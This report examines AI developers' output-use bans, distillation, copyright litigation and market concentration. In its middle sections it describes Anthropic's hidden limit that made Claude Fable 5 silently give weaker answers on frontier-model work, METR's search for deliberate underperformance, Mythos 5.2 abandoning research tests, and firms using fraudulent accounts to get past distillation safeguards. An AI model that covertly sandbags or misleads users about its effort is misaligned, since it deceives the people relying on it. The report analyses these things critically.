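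Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that Westlaw's headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that ROSS's copying was not fair use because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. The court upheld the trial judge's finding of infringement for 2,243 headnotes. ROSS's tool showed users only passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain, so the relevant copying all took place while preparing the training data.

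The judges did not find the case easy. The ABA Journal reported that Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge, had changed his mind by 2025 after an earlier opinion less favorable to Thomson Reuters. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeals court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. The objection is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language. But the editors also decide which points matter and make each note understandable on its own.

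Model outputs lack those human choices. If Claude summarized the same opinion in nearly the same words, the summary would probably have no author in the legal sense, and a rival could copy it for training without needing a fair use defense. A developer's complaint about distillation may otherwise closely match Thomson Reuters' complaint about ROSS, with a direct competitor offering a cheaper product for a similar purpose, but it would fail as a copyright claim without a copyrighted work.

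Copyright also let Thomson Reuters sue ROSS for infringement whether or not ROSS had ever accepted Westlaw's terms. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused ROSS a license and that ROSS then got the content through LegalEase, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. An AI developer whose outputs reached a rival through a middleman would probably have no copyright claim against the rival.

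The ruling may even hurt developers, since they train on other people's copyrighted work. The court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the court's reasoning to be tested in the generative AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) takes the rightsholders' side.

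### The developers' best case

Henderson and Lemley's analysis is strongest against standard terms that bind millions of users. A developer would have a stronger case against a large business customer that had negotiated its contract. Alsup explicitly excluded contracts between two sophisticated parties from his reasoning, and such a customer could not plausibly claim it had never seen the restriction. In a court that follows *ProCD*, the developer might well win.

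The case would also be stronger if the defendant had an account with the developer. The developer could show when the customer accepted the terms, what it asked and how many answers it collected, and would not have to trace text that had passed between several parties. It would be harder to prove that a particular model had learned from those answers and to put a value on the damage.

Deception makes the developer's case stronger. If a company opens accounts under false names to hide that it is a competitor, the wrong includes lying to get access as well as copying, and the lie could be the extra element that avoids preemption. In *Lasercomb*, the defendants escaped liability for infringement, but the court upheld the finding that they had committed fraud. In 2022, a California federal court ruled that hiQ Labs, a data analytics company that scraped LinkedIn profiles, had breached LinkedIn's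 user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. Some of hiQ's defenses were still undecided when the companies settled.

Customers who use false names might also be more exposed to the claims that are weak against an ordinary customer. Misrepresentation can be an improper way to obtain a trade secret, and someone who returns under a new identity after a ban no longer has the permission that protected the officer in *Van Buren*. These arguments are plausible but largely untested for AI models.

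Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through millions of queries. If Anthropic could prove that they used false identities, it would have many of these advantages. But all three companies are Chinese, and an American judgment may be hard to collect from a company with few assets in the United States.

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms of use. No lawsuit over an output-use ban seems to have become public since then, though there may have been a private arbitration or a little-noticed filing. Litigation costs can't fully explain the lack of known lawsuits, because these developers are some of the richest companies in the world.

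A better explanation may be that either outcome in court carries risks for developers. A ruling that copyright law preempts an output-use ban would weaken the clause against every other customer. Website owners could cite a ruling in the developer's favor against developers that scraped their pages in breach of the sites' terms.

The US government has a similar conflict. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that the Justice Department filed a brief in September 2026, in a case against OpenAI, defending training on copyrighted text as fair use. Yet the government treats Chinese developers' training on American models' outputs as an attack. A defendant accused of distillation would quote the department's brief. Until a court rules, a developer can keep the clause in its terms, where it may deter cautious customers, and close the accounts of customers it catches breaking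 it.

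## How do developers enforce the clauses without a court?

A developer that sells API access to a model can enforce its terms without suing. It can close a customer's account or change how the model responds to certain requests, and it does not have to prove a breach first. The best-documented cases involve Anthropic.

### Cutting off customers

Windsurf sells a coding assistant that offered Claude to its users. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude, while news outlets were reporting that OpenAI might buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly gave the possible purchase as a major reason, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI providers have already used their control over access*. (ChatGPT-6 wrote the text of that article, but many news outlets covered the cutoff at the time.)

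Kaplan's reason concerned who might buy Windsurf, not anything Windsurf had done. Windsurf was still building the same kind of product, so Anthropic went beyond enforcing its anti-competitor clause, and Windsurf could not have protected itself by reading the terms more carefully. OpenAI never bought the company, but Windsurf had already lost much of its supply.

Anthropic relied on its terms in August 2025 when it revoked OpenAI's API access. It said that OpenAI had used Claude's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch, and that this broke the rule against using the service to build a competing product. OpenAI acknowledged the cutoff and pointed out that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

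Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on what its staff did with Claude. If they had Claude write software for training GPT-5, the clause clearly covers that. If they gave both models the same problems to see which did better, that was an ordinary comparison, which helps to build a product only indirectly. Hetzscholdt notes that a startup has to guess where its supplier draws this line. Unlike OpenAI, a small company that depends on Claude could not fall back on its own models.

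Closing an account also takes away a customer's permitted uses along with the forbidden one. In 2026, Anthropic tried something more selective.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners because of its hacking abilities, but has extra safeguards. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, inspect requests for signs of misuse. When one detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

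*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the post left out another category, requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document that describes the model's safety tests. The category included requests about pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and largest round of training), the infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of machine learning chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively instead of handing them to Opus, and Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

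Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which named several ways to weaken the answers:

- Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model receives it.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest alone, so a developer can make a modified version of a model cheaply.

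Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could have been large. If each sent as much traffic as the average customer, and together they sent nearly all the affected requests, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. They probably send much more than average, which would make the share lower.

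Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who are building equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", a phrase from its February risk report. It admitted that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also tied the limit to the ban on competing models in its terms of service, arguing that a technical limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". There is some sense in this, because the clause alone would withhold Claude's help only from rivals that keep their promises.

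### The objections and the reversal

The reaction was fast and almost entirely hostile. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying its user. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to set visible limits on biology and cybersecurity, but asked why AI research did not get a visible classifier too. He saw the difference as a sign that Anthropic was protecting its lead.

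Goldman (2026) collected more objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers working on cancer or Alzheimer's would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

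Neyshabur's complaint is weaker than the others if the classifiers worked as Anthropic described, because the limit was meant to cover frontier language models, not all of machine learning. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether a classifier had made a mistake. Because the targeted requests are so rare, even if the classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary request in 10,000, those errors would make up about a third of everything it flagged.

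The hidden limit was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the system card, in which Anthropic assesses, among other risks, whether Claude might undermine research at other large AI developers on its own initiative. The limit would have made Claude do a mild version of this by design, and a customer who noticed something wrong could not have told whether the cause was the limit or Claude acting on its own.

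*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, is more sympathetic. It argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others develop frontier models, even if its motives are partly competitive, and that only the secrecy was a serious mistake.

Anthropic backed down on June 10, a day after the launch. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a visible safeguard. In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 now answers the flagged request, and the user sees which model responded. In the main API, the request fails by default and the customer's software receives the reason, but customers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

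The visible version has drawbacks too. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and it had generally favored catching too much over too little so that it could launch sooner. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade that Wednesday. That error was harmless because the user could see it, report it and ask another model.

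Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction. A rival that wants help with a pretraining pipeline still gets the weaker model.

### Abilities that Anthropic held back in training

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. According to Hetzscholdt, the company disclosed that during training it had deliberately limited the models' improvement in the research skills that could most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as optimizing the software that runs on AI chips and improving the architecture of large language models. Anthropic estimated that the new models were about as good at these tasks as the earlier Opus 5.5. It said it had not limited skills in traditional machine learning or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A separate safeguard visibly sends a narrow class of requests to Opus 5.

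A limit of this kind works differently from a classifier. Fable 5 could help with a pretraining pipeline, and Anthropic decided request by request whether to allow it. If a model never acquired an ability, no user can get it by rewording a prompt. But Anthropic also cannot notify users when they reach the limit, because no classifier flags their requests. Users have to rely on Anthropic's general description of what it held back.

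METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, mainly because of how it performed on a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. The model evidently still improved at some AI research even though some of its research skills were held back. However, METR tested an early version and reported what it had observed by September 23. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

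METR also looked for the deliberate underperformance that Fable 5's critics had feared and found no meaningful cases. It acknowledged that its methods could miss sophisticated underperformance or a decision the model never put into words. Hetzscholdt's article reports that the model often refused a handful of AI research tasks, and that some of the refusals came from the model itself.

Suspicion has not gone away. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users' work, but that its system card describes Mythos 5.2 giving up without running an experiment in 63% of certain research tests. Customers can't easily tell a model that gives up early from one that its developer has restricted. Because Anthropic once announced a hidden limit, it now has a harder time persuading people that a disappointing answer was not deliberate.

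### How the US government came to support the bans

Classifiers and account closures did not stop distillation, and in February 2026 American developers raised the problem publicly and with Congress. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

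Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to grade other answers, outputs that are especially useful for training. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

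Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and information from other firms. It does not sell Claude in China, so the companies would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its output-use ban. Anthropic also connected distillation to export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. It argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress had wrongly convinced people that the controls were failing, when much of that progress came from American models. (How far distillation really closes the gap is a separate empirical question.)

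All of these figures come from a competitor of the accused companies. In June, Lambert wrote that Anthropic's claims included too few facts to be fully believable, and asked why the company could not prevent the behavior. He distinguished between tricking a model into revealing reasoning that its developer hides and paying for its normal answers. If the Chinese developers were mostly paying for answers, he had little sympathy for companies that wanted the government to act against them, even though those companies' terms forbade the practice.

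On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI sided with the developers in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They described distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

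The agencies claim, among other things, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3's weights 48 days after Fable 5 launched, so it would have had to work quickly. It would also have had to get past the distillation classifiers that Fable 5 had from the start. If the claim is right, those classifiers did not work very well against a determined rival, and Moonshot broke another developer's competitive restriction to build a model that it then released under its own restriction.

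Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had been out since January. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, so distilling it would not ordinarily break any competitive restriction. These errors are a reason not to treat every item in the advisory as established, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

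In their advisory, the agencies treat breaches of the developers' terms of use as part of the wrongdoing. This gives output-use bans some official support, which no court has given them. But an advisory does not make a breach of contract a crime, and it is up to the developers to carry out the recommendations. The agencies advise them to monitor accounts for unusual use, to share their findings with each other and with cloud companies, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data.

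That last recommendation closely resembles what Anthropic had apologized for three months earlier. The agencies were targeting large-scale copying by companies that hide who they are, whereas Fable 5's hidden limit could affect any customer who asked about pretraining. But developers have to act on suspicion, and a university group that collects thousands of answers to study a model's biases may look suspicious too. It would then publish results based on answers the developer had secretly degraded. Anthropic had said in February that it was developing countermeasures to make outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The agencies' advice is safe to follow only if a developer can do this reliably.

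### Was Fable 5's limit about safety or competition?

In the system card, Anthropic gives a safety reason for the original version of the limit but calls it "competitive use safeguards" in a heading. What the limit covers and who is exempt are better evidence of its purpose than the heading or the stated reason.

The limit's scope is evidence that Anthropic was not mainly protecting its sales. Its anti-competitor clause covers any competing product, but the classifiers covered only frontier model development. The startup with the coding assistant competes with Claude Code and may well be breaching the clause, yet nothing in Anthropic's description of the classifiers suggests they would stop it. A company that mainly wanted to protect its sales would have started with products like that. The limit also covered the design of AI chips, which speeds up the whole field, including companies that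 do not sell models. But the few organizations that build pretraining pipelines for frontier models include Anthropic's most important competitors, so the limit was not commercially neutral despite its narrow scope.

Whether a limit is visible is weaker evidence of the developer's motive than the critics assumed. A developer may sincerely want to hide a safety limit, because people who know they have hit it can try again with different wording. But that reason applies at least as much to hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons, and Anthropic showed them a notice. It withheld the notice only from potential competitors. Visibility matters more for accountability, because outsiders can test a disclosed limit, count its errors and compare it with its stated purpose.

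Equal treatment is a harder test for Anthropic to pass. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards, which implies that a developer with good safeguards should be able to get the full model. Anthropic already invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine to apply for the less restricted model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A similar program for AI developers would fit the safety reason. It would also mean helping a rival such as Google if its precautions were good enough, which a company concerned only with competition would never do. Anthropic would still have to judge its competitors' safety, so the program would be more credible if an outside body decided who qualified.

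Howard's objection about internal use is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, including for research on models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a November METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the danger is that AI development as a whole moves too fast, this acceleration matters as much as any other developer's, and probably more, because Anthropic is one of the leaders. If the danger is only that careless developers catch up, Anthropic can consistently exempt itself. But any developer could claim to be cautious, and customers have little way to check.

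The limit in the November models might do better on this test if Anthropic's researchers use the same model the company sells, because they would lack the missing ability too. In that case, Anthropic has slowed its own research along with its rivals', which is good evidence that it takes the risk seriously. If it keeps a version without the limit for its own staff, the restriction does Anthropic little harm and leaves its rivals further behind.

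## How could the clauses strengthen leading developers, and how could they help rivals?

How much a restriction sets rivals back depends on their alternatives. A company barred from using Claude's answers to develop a competing model can pay for its own research, use another model's answers, or give up, and these choices affect the market differently.

### A higher cost of catching up

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. Pretraining on huge amounts of text produces a capable base model, and post-training trains it to follow instructions, write working code and use tools. Distillation helps mostly with post-training. Without a stronger model to learn from, a developer has to design its own exercises and grading methods and find out by trial and error which work.

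Only companies that obey an output-use ban bear this extra cost. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that pretrained its Inkling model independently but began post-training with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Using data from GPT or Claude in the same way would have broken those models' terms. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* concludes that American makers of open-weight models "end up distilling the distillation", because the Chinese models were themselves trained on the outputs of American ones.

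The ban therefore leaves Thinking Machines learning from Kimi instead of Claude, which is a much smaller disadvantage than having no teacher model. It also protects OpenAI and Anthropic more against law-abiding American startups than against the Chinese developers they complain about. This imbalance is real, even though Sequoia invests in startups and so has an interest in cheaper access to the leading models.

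### Customers who stay customers

Some of a leader's most likely future rivals are its customers. The startup with the coding assistant begins by paying a supplier for every answer from its large model. After a year it has records of many requests, the answers, and which answers programmers accepted. It could train a small model on these records to handle routine requests, and pay for the large model only for hard ones. If the supplier's terms forbid this, the startup keeps paying for every answer. Some terms are stricter. The ones Henderson and Lemley collected for Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from Cohere, prohibited generating data for commercial purposes, even for benchmarking.

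Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this kind of dependence in a two-period theoretical model. A developer sets its fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and tooling it provides and how many usage rights it grants. A customer adapts the developer's AI model for its own users and gets better at doing so. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model. Openness makes the original easier to adapt, but it also makes switching easier, because some of the published material works with the competing model. The customer still has a reason to stay, because its experience applies mostly to the original.

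In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer learns. If the customer learns little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If the customer learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer from switching. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers its fee so that the customer builds up experience, and can then be more open. The analysis doesn't cover output-use bans, but a ban would plausibly make it harder to leave. A customer could take its records of past answers to almost any other model, but the ban prohibits it from training a replacement on them.

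Simply requiring openness could backfire, according to the same model. A developer that must open up fully can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to offer the low fee. The higher fee can discourage adaptation so much that overall welfare falls. This problem can disappear if customers can take their experience with them when they switch.

### Uncertainty and investors

A clause can deter a new company even if the developer never enforces it. Suppose a product costs $10 million to build and would bring in $15 million. If there is a one-in-three chance that the developer will cut the company off before it earns anything, the expected revenue is $10 million, and an investor can expect no profit. Because Anthropic's clause against competing products is vague, an investor has to guess this probability.

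Customers worried about relying on a supplier that might compete with them even before the best-known cutoffs. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, cite a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to compete with the company's customers as a sign of how uneasy those customers were. A startup can reduce this risk by using several suppliers, as the coding tool Cursor did, but this protects it less if all the suppliers have similar terms. It is hard to know how many companies the clauses have deterred, because there is no record of the products they decided not to build.

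### Control over hosting

A developer that releases weights under a permissive license has little control over what others charge for access, because any cloud company can host the model. The hosts compete on price until they earn little more than their computers cost. Kimi K3's hosting rule changes this by requiring almost every established host to make a deal with Moonshot. Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of the revenue. Moonshot could also refuse a deal to any host that undercuts the price of its API. For now, though, Moonshot has good reason to want many hosts, since it had too few computers to meet demand and paused new sign-ups around K3's launch.

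The hosting rule could also strengthen developers that had no part in it. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the US government prohibit the use of freely downloaded weights. Interconnected points out that the government could more easily stop a contract with Moonshot, either by blocking the transaction or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. American hosts might then have to drop K3 all at once, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic with one fewer cheap competitor.

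### Who would pay for the first model?

Without the same restrictions, however, the model that rivals want to compete with might not exist. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), a technical paper on editing a model's written reasoning so that rivals learn less from it, argues that preventing unauthorized distillation strengthens the incentive to keep investing in new models. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work.

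Suppose a leader must spend 100 to build a model. Over the model's life, the leader would earn 130 with no rival, or 50 with one. The rival would also earn 50. It could build a comparable model independently for 80, or distill the leader's for 10.

Without a ban, the rival would distill the model and make a profit of 40. The leader foresees that it would earn only 50 on an investment of 100, so it does not build the model, and the rival has nothing to distill. With a permanent ban that works, the rival would have to spend 80 to earn 50, so it stays out. The leader invests and makes a profit of 30, but users have only one supplier.

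A temporary ban can make it worthwhile for the leader to build the model and for a rival to compete with it later. Suppose the ban covers a fraction *t* of the model's life and earnings arrive evenly. The leader earns 130*t* + 50(1 − *t*), or 50 + 80*t*, which covers its costs if *t* is at least 0.625. The rival can earn 50(1 − *t*) after the ban ends, which is more than the 10 it spends on distillation if *t* is below 0.8. For a model with a life of two years, the ban would have to last at least 15 months but less than about 19.

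| Situation | Rival's best option if the leader builds | Leader's profit if it builds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | Distill for 10 | 50 − 100 = −50 | The leader does not invest |
| Permanent ban | Stay out | 130 − 100 = 30 | The leader is alone |
| Ban for 70% of the model's life | Distill for 10 afterwards | 106 − 100 = 6 | Both compete, and the rival makes 5 |
| Permanent ban, but independent building costs 40 | Build for 40 | 50 − 100 = −50 | The leader does not invest |
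| Permanent ban that nobody can enforce | Distill for 10 | 50 − 100 = −50 | The leader does not invest |

If building a model independently costs only 40, the ban no longer protects the leader, because the rival can enter without copying and still make 10. Users may also get a model without the ban, because a developer that spends 40 to build one still makes 10 if a copier reduces its earnings to 50.

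An unenforceable ban does not help the leader either. If the leader thinks the ban will hold with probability *p*, it expects to earn 50 + 80*p*, so it needs to be at least 62.5% confident before it invests. That is a high threshold, because no developer is known to have tested such a clause in court.

The example also assumes that a leader with a rival cannot recover its costs. If the leader earned 110 alongside the rival instead of 50, it would build the model without a ban. The ban would then only keep the rival out and raise the leader's profit from 10 to 30. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building more expensive models while, by their own account, competitors were distilling them, which suggests that leaders may be able to recover their costs despite rivals. But their investors may be counting on future profits that copying could prevent.

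Sequoia Capital proposes that leading developers sell the right to train on their outputs instead of refusing it. In the original example, this would not cover the leader's cost of 100, because the leader would have only 90 even if the rival handed over its whole profit of 40. Selling training rights can work only if the two companies' combined revenue is more than the 110 they spend.

### What copying does for users

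Once the leader has built its model, copying seems to benefit users. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) analyzes a competitor that buys answers from the leader at the normal price and trains on them. The competitor's model improves as it buys more answers, but with diminishing returns, and it never becomes as good as the original. Users who care most about quality stay with the leader, those who care less choose the cheaper copy, and the rest buy nothing.

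In one of their illustrations, the leader's model has a quality of 1 and a price of 0.60, while the copy has half the quality and costs 0.15. Without the copy, 40 of every 100 potential users would buy the leader's model. With the copy available, 10 buy the leader's model and 60 choose the copy. The leader's revenue falls from 24 to 6, not counting what the competitor pays for answers. Users' total benefit, minus what they pay, rises from 8 to 12.5.

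The leader can respond by releasing its own small model. If that model matches the copy's quality at a slightly lower price, the leader wins those 60 users and its revenue recovers to almost 15, minus a retraining cost of 1. That is still far below 24, but this response requires no clause, court or detection system, and the large developers already sell smaller versions of their models.

A penalty protects the leader better. Sen and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty deters distillation completely if the risk of getting caught rises in a suitable way with the amount copied. But the leader can then charge a monopoly price. Their analysis also takes the leader's model as given, so it leaves out the loss to users if fear of copying stops a developer from building a model.

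Preventing copying justifies an output-use ban better than it justifies a broad anti-competitor clause. The coding startup pays for every answer its assistant uses, so its API fees help cover the cost of the large model. Forbidding the startup's product mainly protects the developer's own coding tool. The developer could reply that it needs the higher margin on that tool to recover what it spent on the model, but it would have to show that API fees are not enough.

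### Why 700 million users, or $20 million?

Meta has allowed distillation since Llama 3.1, so its user-count cap has little to do with copying. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Meta could offer its models free to everyone below the cap because doing so did not undercut its main business, advertising. They add that Meta's first Llama model was clearly behind the leaders, so Meta could hardly have become relevant by charging for it.

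A company with 700 million monthly users can usually train a model itself, though Plume, the hypothetical messaging company, is an exception. At just one dollar per user per year, a company that size would earn more than five times the $130 million that the research group Epoch AI estimated for the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Losing access to Llama delays such a company and adds to its expenses but rarely keeps it out of the market, so the cap does little to harm competition or hold back large rivals. It may give small firms a slight head start, because they can add a Llama assistant immediately while a larger company has to build or buy one.

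Moonshot's $20 million revenue threshold affects companies with far fewer alternatives. A host at the threshold would have to spend all its revenue for six and a half years to pay for a training run as expensive as Gemini Ultra's. Most hosts earn their money by renting out computers and running other companies' models. They can't replace K3 with a model of their own, but they can host DeepSeek's models under an MIT license. How much Moonshot can charge them therefore depends on how strongly customers prefer K3 to the best free alternative.

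The threshold protects small hosts from larger ones, but only while they stay small. A host that has built its business on K3 and then passes $20 million has to negotiate with a supplier it can hardly do without.

### Would the weights be available without the restriction?

Moonshot's history supports the idea that a restriction can make open release more attractive. Its first Kimi model was closed and drew so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, as Interconnected recounts. Releasing the weights made Moonshot well known, but other companies could earn money from hosting its models without paying it. K3's license lets Moonshot keep the publicity and collect some of that money.

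*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how open a developer chooses to make its AI model. In its economic model, a developer that chooses more openness gives up direct revenue but gains reputation and benefits from other companies' improvements. The better its AI model is to begin with, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed, because it can sell access without outside help. It may release a weaker AI model partly openly so that another company can improve it.

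A restriction that preserves some revenue makes partial openness more attractive than releasing a model freely or keeping it closed. It might therefore lead a developer to publish a model it would have kept closed, or to restrict one it would have released freely. Moonshot did something like the second when it gave K3 a tighter license than K2's, which was nearly unrestricted. But it might have kept a model as strong as K3 closed if it could not have charged hosts.

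A cap is neither necessary nor sufficient for open release. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models without a cap while keeping its flagship models closed. Meta had a cap but still introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights in April 2026, as Xu and colleagues note.

### Would computing costs concentrate the market anyway?

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training is a large fixed cost, while each additional answer costs little. Suppose training costs 100 and each answer costs 1. A single developer that supplies 100 answers spends 2 per answer. If two developers supply 50 answers each, they spend 3 per answer, because both have to pay for training.

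Leading developers also have other advantages. The same model can write code and plan holidays, so they can spread its training cost over many industries. They can also get scarce chips and researchers more easily, and they can keep their methods secret. Vipra and Korinek expected a few companies to dominate the frontier, with intense competition behind it, where less advanced chips and widely available skills are enough.

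More developers soon reached the frontier than this argument implied. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra had revised their paper and described "fierce competition." Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But Korinek and Vipra still warn that economies of scale may concentrate the market later. Spending on computing power for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year, and they expected access to computing power to remain a bottleneck.

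*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, published by the Mercatus Center, argues more optimistically that high costs do not keep out newcomers who can raise the money, and that open models save them much of the expense. But those savings depend on the license. Llama 2 was free to download, but its license barred newcomers from using it to improve a model outside the Llama family.

If computing costs are high enough, the clauses don't affect whether a rival enters the market. Suppose the rival in the numerical example must spend 60 on computing power for a base model before it can distill for 10. It would spend 70 to earn 50, so it stays out with or without a ban. If the base model costs 30, the rival would spend 40 in total and enter, unless a ban forced it to spend 80 on building independently. The clauses matter most to developers that can afford a base model but not all the research needed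 to catch up.

Leading developers may also have advantages that do not come from a license. Stratechery argues that Anthropic and OpenAI probably have some of the lowest costs for answers of a given quality, because they serve so many customers and use their best models to improve efficiency. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's Sol costs $30, but K3 saves nothing if it needs twice as many tokens for the same task. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points to customers who keep paying several times the price of open models, partly because switching is costly and partly to have a supplier they can hold accountable. An output-use ban adds little to these advantages unless cheap copies are keeping the leaders' prices down.

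## What does the evidence show about the clauses and market concentration?

The market for AI models is fairly competitive or highly concentrated, depending on what one counts. Any effect of the clauses would have to be detected in a measure of concentration that can differ tenfold between definitions.

### Tokens, dollars and downloads

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hundreds of models from different developers, so its records can be used to compare developers' usage shares. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the shares for July 20, 2026 to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. The HHI was 1,149, well below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. The largest developer had a 19% share.

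*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses more detailed OpenRouter records, which include what customers paid. In April 2026, the index was 1,117 by tokens but 3,436 by dollars. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is about nine by tokens and three by dollars. Open-weight models explain much of the difference. They processed 48% of the tokens but brought in only 15% of the money, so a token from a closed model cost about five times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

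The two measures also moved in opposite directions between January 2024 and April 2026, with the index falling 26% when measured in tokens and rising 72% when measured in dollars. Cheap open models spread quickly, while a growing share of spending went to a few developers. The dollar measure probably matters more for long-run competition, because a developer needs revenue to pay for its next model.

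Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens. Software developers probably make up an unusually large share of its customers. Its data exclude usage that companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and all use of the ChatGPT app.

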